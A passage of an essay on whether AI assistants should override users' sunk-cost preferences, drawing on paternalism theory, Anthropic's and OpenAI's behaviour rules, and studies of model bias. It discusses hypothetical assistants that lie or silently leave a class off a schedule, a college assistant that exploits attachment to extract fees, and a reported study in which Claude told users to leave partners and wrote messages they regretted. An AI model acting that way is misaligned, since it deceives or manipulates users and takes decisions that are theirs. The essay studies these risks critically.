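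It also matters whether we are correcting someone's means or their ends. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man jumps out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground. He has the facts wrong, and restraining him helps him get what he wants. But if he jumps because he values spontaneity, restraining him means rejecting that value.

Suppose the assistant leaves Tuesday free without telling the person. On the error reading, the person wants pleasant evenings and useful knowledge, and the 90 already spent is distorting their judgement about how to get them. The assistant is then a soft paternalist, because it corrects only the means. On the value reading, the person understands their situation and avoiding waste is one of their ends, so leaving Tuesday free is hard paternalism, because it overrides that end. The person's choices alone can't show which reading is right.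 A designer who has classified concern for sunk costs as a bias will therefore impose hard paternalism on everyone who sincerely hates waste, while believing it to be soft.

Even if such preferences are errors, the assistant has only limited permission to correct them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's version of soft paternalism allows us to inform people and point out flaws in their reasoning, but we must respect the voluntary choice they then make. The person who was told the class is full had already heard about the 90 and decided, so overruling them was hard paternalism, even if they were mistaken about means.

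### What the corrector doesn't know

Anyone who corrects people's preferences to help them by their own standards has to know those standards. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, argue that policymakers usually don't know them. They borrow the argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who objected to socialist planning on the grounds that no central planner could gather the scattered knowledge people use to run their own affairs.

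As with the mug prices, finding an inconsistency doesn't show which value is the true one. In Rizzo and Whitman's example, an employee values extra holiday more when the contract already includes it than when they would have to bargain for it.

They also cite a study by Joel Waldfogel, who found that people got 10–18% more value per dollar from things they bought themselves than from gifts. If friends and relatives choose worse for us than we do, officials will presumably do worse still. But partners, and possibly grandparents, were exceptions, so an assistant that has read years of someone's messages might do better than an official. Part of the gap may also exist because some people like a jumper more if they picked it themselves. That would itself be a history-dependent preference, which no giver could satisfy.

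To correct a bias, an assistant needs to know how strong it is in each person, not just that it exists. Suppose the assistant's argument for quitting a course makes finishing feel 45 worse to everyone. For a student with a λ of 0.5 who has paid 90, this cancels the pull of the money, so they quit and, on the error reading, gain 20. Another student ignores sunk costs and is enjoying the course, so finishing is worth 20 more to them than quitting. The same argument makes finishing feel 25 worse than quitting, so they quit and lose 20.

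People can err in opposite directions. *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2021) cites a study in which 29% of people gave too much weight to the present when choosing between sums of money, while 37% gave too much weight to the future. Urging everyone to be patient would make the second group's error worse. Behaviour that looks like a lapse may also be part of a plan, as when a dieter allows herself dessert at weekends. Similarly, someone finishing a dull course may be keeping a resolution they made after dropping three others.

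AI systems may be able to gather some of this knowledge. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built a system that infers people's motives from patterns across what they do on their computers. On a scale from −3 to 3, its conclusions scored higher than an existing method's for depth (1.17 vs. −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 vs. 1.72). In a trial, the system observed 12 people for at least four days each, and an assistant that used its conclusions proposed actions that better addressed their underlying needs.

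Such a system might work out that someone is attending because they hate waste. It still couldn't tell whether hating waste was a mistake, so part of the objection would remain. Rizzo and Whitman's argument is also much weaker against advice than against steering. They accept that an expert's general knowledge can be useful as advice, since people can combine it with what they know about their own lives.

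### Being overruled

An assistant that knew everything might still wrong people by overruling them. Suppose the lie about the full class works, and the person quits and gains 20. On a Kantian view, the assistant has treated them as a mere means to their own good. Others hold that making one's own decisions is part of a good life, in which case the 20 doesn't count the loss of making this decision freely. Both views imply that the lie was wrong even if the person never discovers it.

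Someone whom an assistant tricked into quitting an evening commitment has the same free evenings as someone who quit after thinking it over. Anyone who thinks the tricked person has a grievance, whatever happens next, accepts that how an outcome came about can matter in its own right. A designer who treats every concern about how an outcome came about as an error would have to dismiss that grievance too.

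Making decisions for people may also leave them worse at deciding. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* quotes Mill, who compared our mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. It also cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on exams they took without it. But schoolwork has right answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about people's ability to decide what they want.

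### One judgement repeated a million times

A friend who wrongly talks someone out of a decision harms one person, and other people get advice from other friends. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries about one system steering everyone. He argues that societies learn by letting many people think and adapt separately, and that large-scale AI nudging would suppress this.

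Suppose a million people are in the same position as the person on the course, and a designer estimates a 40% chance that each of them sincerely hates waste. That is just below the 4/9 threshold, so the assistant steers them all towards quitting. If the estimate is right, 600,000 people gain 20 each and 400,000 lose 25 each, for a net gain of 2 million. Steering everyone is therefore justified by this calculation, even though nobody now finishes a course to avoid waste. If 60% of them actually hate waste, there is a net loss of 7 million.

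The loss would also be hard to detect. If almost nobody finished, people would have few examples of what finishing is like, and a new preference learner trained on their choices would predict that hardly anyone minds waste. Personalisation helps only if it extends to what the assistant counts as an error. An assistant could take account of each user's favourite subjects and free evenings and still apply the same view of sunk costs to all of them.

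### Sunstein's defence of choice engines

Sunstein's best-known reply to critics of nudging is that some "choice architecture" is unavoidable, because people always choose in some setting and the setting affects what they choose. A calendar, for instance, has to show something on Tuesday. Making people decide for themselves doesn't avoid paternalism, because many people would rather not have to choose, as Sunstein points out in *Forcing people to choose is paternalistic*.

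Koralus compares the argument that nudging is unavoidable to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities. Many old cities grew without a plan, and calling their layout "planning" doesn't give anyone a reason to redesign them. He also notes that framing effects are harder to find than popular books suggest, and that one analysis found no evidence that nudges work after it corrected for publication bias. An assistant does need some default, but it doesn't follow that the default should correct people. If the person has asked for the class to be on Tuesday, the assistant can follow that request.

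Sunstein's more ambitious proposal is to use AI to correct errors while leaving people free to choose. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes "choice engines", which ask people about themselves and then recommend options. A mildly paternalistic engine might label a car "Best For You". A moderately paternalistic one might add obstacles, such as extra clicks or an "Are you sure?" prompt. A highly paternalistic one might block the other options. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) maintains that such systems can respect autonomy and dignity while helping people overcome biases.

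Sunstein agrees with Rizzo and Whitman that treating everyone alike can backfire. Calorie labels, for example, seem to have more effect on people who already control their eating than on those who struggle to. Some people would pay not to receive reports on their energy use. Sunstein sees this as a reason to use AI, because it can help those who need help and leave the others alone.

The proposal is most convincing when people agree on the aim but find the facts hard to work out. A choice engine can convert a car's fuel economy into dollars over five years, and few buyers would object. For the course, it could similarly show that ten evenings remain and the college gives no refunds. But Sunstein also lists loss aversion and an "excessive" preference for the status quo among the biases an engine might correct, and correcting the second requires someone to decide how much preference is excessive.

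Sunstein's standard is still people's purified preferences. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman shares Infante and colleagues' doubt that people have stable purified preferences. Rizzo and Whitman add that Sunstein tends to assume the missing knowledge instead of showing how to get it. They cite an experiment in which car buyers had to pass a quiz on fuel costs, but the information had no significant effect on what they bought. The buyers may have had some other bias, or they may have wanted more legroom.

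Sunstein accepts in *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026) that leaving people alone makes a great deal of sense when they differ from one another, know enough and are free from bias. The person who hates waste differs from others and knows the facts. The dispute is over whether they are also free from bias, so his test can't settle their case.

### When deferring does the harm

An assistant that never questions anyone also poses risks. Suppose someone has put 20,000 into a failing food stall and asks for help applying to borrow another 5,000. A deferential assistant might polish the application and praise their persistence. Even if they care deeply about not giving up, they would want to know that the stall's takings don't cover its rent. If the assistant has seen the accounts and doesn't mention this, it is flattering them rather than respecting their autonomy.

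The risk is worse when the assistant profits from the user's weakness. In 2024, Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars. Its suggestions included letting customers take the car home so they would start to feel it was theirs, and getting small commitments from them early. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) warn in *Algorithmic Harm* that personalisation can make this kind of harm worse for people who lack information or have biases.

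Suppose the college also has an assistant, which has estimated the person's λ at 0.5. Quitting feels like a loss of 45 and finishing like a loss of 20, so the college can add a fee of up to 25 for the remaining classes and the person will still finish. Its assistant only has to remind them how much they have already spent. Once they pay the fee, quitting feels like an even larger loss, so the college could do this again with a larger fee, as in the growing losses that Kleinberg and colleagues described.

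If the person's attachment is a mistake, the fee leaves them 45 worse off than if they had quit. If the attachment reflects something they value, finishing was worth 25 more to them than quitting, and the college has taken all of that gain. The reminder is true, and a friend might say the same words to help. But in both cases the college is using the attachment to extract money, so we can object without deciding whether the attachment is a mistake.

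### Arguing someone into agreement

Unlike a default, a conversational assistant may persuade the person that they should quit, then cite their agreement as proof that it was right to correct them. The person's reflective endorsement was supposed to be a check on the assistant, but here the assistant's own arguments produced it.

The Cosmos Institute essay describes how this could build up over time. Someone accepts a recommendation, is pleased with the result and consults the system more often, until its recommendations both follow and shape what they want. To them, this feels like becoming more rational. The essay offers no experiment showing that people's values drift in this way, but an ordinary satisfaction survey wouldn't detect such drift.

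Developers could test for part of the problem by randomly dividing users into two groups and having the assistant argue for quitting to one group and for finishing to the other. If 70% of the first group then endorse quitting and 70% of the second endorse finishing, at least 40% of users would endorse whichever side they heard. Their agreement is evidence of the assistant's skill at persuasion, not of what they want. If 70% of both groups endorse quitting, the arguments made no difference to the overall result, and the assistant has better grounds for thinking that most users want to quit.

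How people change their minds also matters. *Internal and external paternalism* distinguishes standards that people could come to accept by deliberating from those they could accept only through a "nonrational conversion". Someone who thinks that finishing will win back the 90 can check the refund terms and see that they were wrong. A person who hates waste may not have made any such error, so if twenty friendly conversations wear the feeling away, the change looks more like a conversion. Koralus would have assistants ask open, Socratic questions instead of steering people towards an answer. That would help, although an assistant can also steer people by choosing which questions to ask.

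### Four safeguards

The simplest safeguard is for the assistant to say something once and then comply. It might write, "The 90 is gone whether or not you go. I've put the class on Tuesday." This gives a confused person the fact they need and takes only a few seconds for someone who hates waste. It also fits Feinberg's rule. The assistant should say it only once per decision, because repeating it every Tuesday for ten weeks would be nagging. But it should speak up again if there is new information, such as the college announcing refunds until Friday. One sentence may also be too little when someone is about to borrow 5,000 for a failing business. In that case, the assistant should make sure they have understood the figures before it helps.

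Presenting both readings in the even wording suggested earlier makes it harder for the assistant to talk someone into its own view. This suits a person who knows the facts and feels torn. It would be a mistake with someone who expects to get the 90 back. That belief is false, and the assistant shouldn't present it as one of two reasonable opinions. The person should also be free to ignore the question, since they asked for a weekly plan and not a discussion of their values.

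People can also consent in advance. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. When the person enrols, they could tell the assistant, "If I'm only going because I've paid, try to talk me out of it." The assistant would then be following the person's own instruction when it argues with them in November. Rizzo and Whitman describe a worker who has his wages paid into a bank so that he won't drink them on the way home, and they treat that kind of choice as good evidence of what someone wants.

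But the person may have changed their mind by November, and the earlier wish isn't necessarily the truer one. Consent should therefore be specific and easy to withdraw. An instruction to argue for quitting doesn't authorise the assistant to cancel the enrolment, and "do whatever is best for me" is too vague to authorise much. Consent is worth little if the assistant talked the person into giving it.

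The last safeguard is to prefer actions that the person can undo, which favours keeping the class for now. If finishing means a loss of 20 over ten evenings, attending for one more week loses about 2 on the error reading, while wrongly cancelling the enrolment loses 25 on the value reading. But the person can take "one more week" ten times and lose the full 20, so the assistant could offer to review the decision on a date they choose. A change that is easy to undo can also become permanent if the person doesn't notice it. For example, the assistant might leave Tuesday empty without telling them, and they would never make the one click that restores the class.

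All four safeguards assume that the assistant works for the person using it. The college's assistant could mention the 90 only once, describe both readings, get consent in the terms and conditions and let people cancel at any time, yet still time its one reminder for when someone is about to leave. A seller's assistant needs a stricter rule against bringing up past spending to keep a customer, and the customer needs to know who the assistant works for.

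## What current assistants are told to do and what they do

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish rules for how their assistants should behave. The rules on autonomy are close to the first safeguard, which is to speak up once and then comply. They give less guidance on whether to treat a dislike of waste as an error or a value, and several can't be applied until someone decides which it is.

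### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists what Claude should consider when someone gives it a task: what the person is asking for, the goals behind the request, any unstated standards, the person's right to make decisions about their own life, and their long-term wellbeing.

Their examples come from programming but also apply well to the evening course. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. Likewise, it could mention that the 90 is gone and still put the class on Tuesday. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then fix it the user's way. So Claude may argue for quitting, but it shouldn't quietly leave Tuesday free.

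The goal behind the request is harder to identify, because avoiding waste is one of the person's goals only on the value reading. Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. But in a request to schedule a class on Tuesday, only the motive is ambiguous, and Claude could reasonably decide that the motive is not its concern.

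Claude should also care about people's wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". As a guide, Askell and colleagues observe that people generally see "enabling unhealthy patterns" as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. With the failing food stall, an assistant that just polishes the owner's loan application may be enabling an unhealthy pattern, while one that keeps objecting may be moralising. Which of these is happening depends on whether the owner's persistence is unhealthy, which is much the same question as whether it is an error.

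Askell and colleagues do use reflective endorsement, but for a narrower purpose. They accept people's reliance on Claude if those people would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. This test fits the wedding speech well. For the course, Claude could use it to judge whether the person would approve of letting Claude decide for them each week, but not whether they would approve of their own dislike of waste. Claude also has to predict what the person would endorse, and in the experiments on reconsidering, people responded to the same explanation in very different ways.

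### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, from highest to lowest: OpenAI's fixed rules, its other system-level instructions, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI makes as many of its rules guidelines as it can, partly to avoid being paternalistic. The person's request for a class on Tuesday therefore outranks any guideline about good planning.

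OpenAI also worries that an assistant might misunderstand its task and, for example, delete every file when a user asks it to clean up their desktop. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend most on its assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. In the course example, cancelling the enrolment makes sense only if the error reading is right, whereas scheduling the class requires no view about why the person wants to go. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a September 2025 revision also added instructions for assistants that act on a user's behalf to stay within an agreed scope and prefer reversible actions. Both principles count against cancelling.

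The rules about steering and flattery depend more on which reading is right. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its announcement of the February 2025 version, OpenAI said its models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda. But a designer who thinks the person is making a mistake will regard arguing for quitting as helping that person get what they want, not as pursuing an agenda.

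The same version has a rule called "Don't be sycophantic", one of the changes thezvi discusses in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Praising the person's persistence is flattery if finishing the course is an error, but it could be sincere support if finishing expresses something they value.

OpenAI reports that a further revision in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification covers someone who expects to get the 90 back by finishing, but not someone who simply minds wasting it.

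### When the college writes the instructions

Anthropic and OpenAI both let businesses build their own assistants, so a college could run one on Claude or an OpenAI model and tell it to discourage students from leaving. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it aims to benefit users, not to maximise revenue or the time they spend on its products. The college may have other priorities, and its instructions as a developer outrank the student's.

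OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, on the theory that those who restrict users too much will lose them to competitors. Competition does little to protect a student who has already paid this college. OpenAI also says it won't allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. That rule would forbid a truthful reminder about the 90, timed for the moment someone tries to leave, if such a reminder counts as manipulation.

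The main test for Claude is whether an instruction makes sense for a legitimate business. Askell and colleagues want it to give businesses less benefit of the doubt when an instruction could do more harm. They also give users some protections that businesses can't override. An instruction to remind students what they have paid sounds like something a legitimate college might ask for, but an instruction to remind them again just before each new fee sounds worse, even though the reminders would be equally true.

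### Do models honour sunk costs themselves?

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended, so we also need evidence of what models do. Most of the relevant experiments put a model in the position of someone who has already spent money.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic experiment on escalation of commitment, which means continuing to invest in a failing plan because of what one has already put in. They asked o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to play a company's financial executive. In one version, the model chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, then learned how that division had performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. In the other version, a predecessor had made the first choice. These are the average amounts that the model gave to the division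 that had received the first $10 million:

| Who made the first investment | Division then did badly | Division then did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

In the original experiment, people were most likely to escalate when they had made the first choice themselves and it had gone badly. The model gave the least money in that situation. The division's prospects easily explain the model's reluctance to fund a failing division, but not why it gave $530,000 less when it had made the first choice itself. This could be a small history-dependent preference, opposite to the human one. But the instructions also differed. When the model had made the first choice, Barkett and colleagues told it that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on good judgement.

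Two other experiments produced a lot of escalation. In the first, a pair of models exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. They escalated in 99.2% of trials when the researchers described them as equals, and in 46.2% when one made the decision and the other only advised. In the second, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget.

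The second result is weak evidence that the model cares about the past. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division, so propping it up could pay off in the future, and the prompt practically described a person who would find it hard to let go. But the result shows that the model can act out this kind of attachment when playing a character.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, looked for the sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, by comparing how often it continued a project under different conditions. Past spending raises the continuation rate in people by about 35 percentage points, but Bose found no sunk cost effect in the model.

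Models are trained on descriptions of many famous psychology experiments, so they may just reproduce the published results. To check for this, Bose used both textbook scenarios and invented ones, and either named the experiment in the prompt or presented it as a routine task. In a test of conformity, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never followed them when the task was presented as routine, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the textbook experiment. Naming the experiment didn't produce the human pattern in a test of sunk costs. This may be because descriptions of the conformity experiment focus on what people do, while descriptions of sunk costs usually add that people are wrong to do it.

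Bose tested only one model for sunk cost effects, but cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible effects across eight models. However, an earlier study by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used tests from that study on three models. Past spending and similar triggers shifted the models' answers by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points on average, but these figures combine sunk costs with three other biases, including a preference for the status quo.

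All of these models are now fairly old. OpenAI removed o4-mini from ChatGPT in February 2026 and had reached GPT-5.6 by July, so newer assistants may behave differently.

Huang and colleagues define a bias as a departure from a correct answer. For the group of biases that includes sunk costs, they count an answer as accurate if it matches the one the model gave without the trigger. A model therefore gets full marks only if past spending makes no difference to its answer, whatever its reasons. That is sensible for a manager whose only goal is profit. But if a developer used such a score to improve a personal assistant, any influence of past spending on its answers would count as an error.

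### Advice to someone who does

Tests of a model's own choices don't show how it would treat a user who takes sunk costs into account. A model that ignores its own sunk costs might still be considerate towards that user, just as someone who never finishes bad books can help a friend find time to finish one.

One of Barkett and colleagues' experiments comes closer, because it made o4-mini a consultant to the executive. The executive had invested in a division five years earlier and now wanted to put another $20 million into it. When the division had done badly, the model supported this plan in none of 500 trials. (The other results are harder to interpret, because Barkett and colleagues sometimes describe their figures as support for the executive's plan and sometimes as support for reinvesting.)

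The model disagreed with the person it was advising, but on either reading there was good reason to disagree. The money belonged to a company that wanted higher earnings, and the executive defended the plan as good strategy, not as a way to avoid wasting the first investment.

A more direct test would give an assistant the same request for a weekly plan from two people, one who paid for the course and one who won it in a raffle. Researchers could record whether the assistant schedules the class without comment, mentions the 90, argues for quitting or leaves Tuesday free, and then vary the reason the person gives. An assistant that argues as hard against "I hate wasting things" as against "I'll get my money back" treats a possible value as a factual mistake. If it argues against neither, it leaves someone with a false belief about a refund.

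The same method would work for the other three preferences, which neither Barkett and colleagues nor Bose tested. An assistant could help sell a new mug and a grandmother's mug, respond to complaints about a fair draw and a rigged one, or suggest replacing a shelf the user had bought or built. If it gave the same advice in both versions, it would be ignoring how the outcome came about.

Until there are results like these, any conclusion is tentative. A model that doesn't show the human pattern, and has read many texts that call it a fallacy, may treat it as an error by default. If such a model acted as the judge in Horter and colleagues' method, it could pass that assumption on to the next assistant.

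There is also reason to doubt this conclusion. o4-mini withdrew money from failing divisions, but kept funding one when it was playing someone who had spent two decades on it. A model may therefore respond differently to "I've already paid 90" and to "I've dropped three courses and promised myself I'd finish this one", because the first sounds like a textbook example of the sunk cost fallacy, while the second explains why finishing matters to the user. If so, assistants are most likely to treat users' values as errors when users don't explain themselves.

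### People who hand over the decision

A default of this kind would most influence users who let the assistant decide. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such users in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used other Claude models to rate each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, adopt the assistant's value judgements in place of their own, or let it make decisions that should reflect the user's values. In a sample that people also rated, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of the human ratings on a four-level scale.

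Severe cases of each risk were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. But if we include moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle involved at least one of the risks, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Users usually invited the assistant to take over, asking questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I do", and they rarely pushed back on the answers. In one group of severe cases, Claude called people's partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users to leave, without helping them think about what they valued in love or commitment. The study doesn't cover history-dependent preferences, but they could easily matter in these conversations. Someone who says "we've been together for nine years" may be honouring a sunk cost or describing a large part of what they would lose, and an assistant that answers "you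 must leave" decides for them which it is.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe got a higher share of positive ratings than average. But ratings were well below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had actually acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. These comparisons involve different users with different problems, so they don't show that any one person would have rated a more restrained answer lower.

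Some users said they regretted what they had done. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them through. They later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the December sample, signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers could detect regret only if the person came back to the same conversation to express it, and people may not regret a decision until months later.

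A developer who trained an assistant on immediate ratings could therefore reward it for taking over decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model, which developers use to score answers during training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over. They generated 32 answers to each conversation and had the model pick the best from larger and larger sets. As the sets grew, the share of picked answers that took over barely changed. Training with that model on these conversations would have done little to make an assistant more or less likely to make people's decisions for them.
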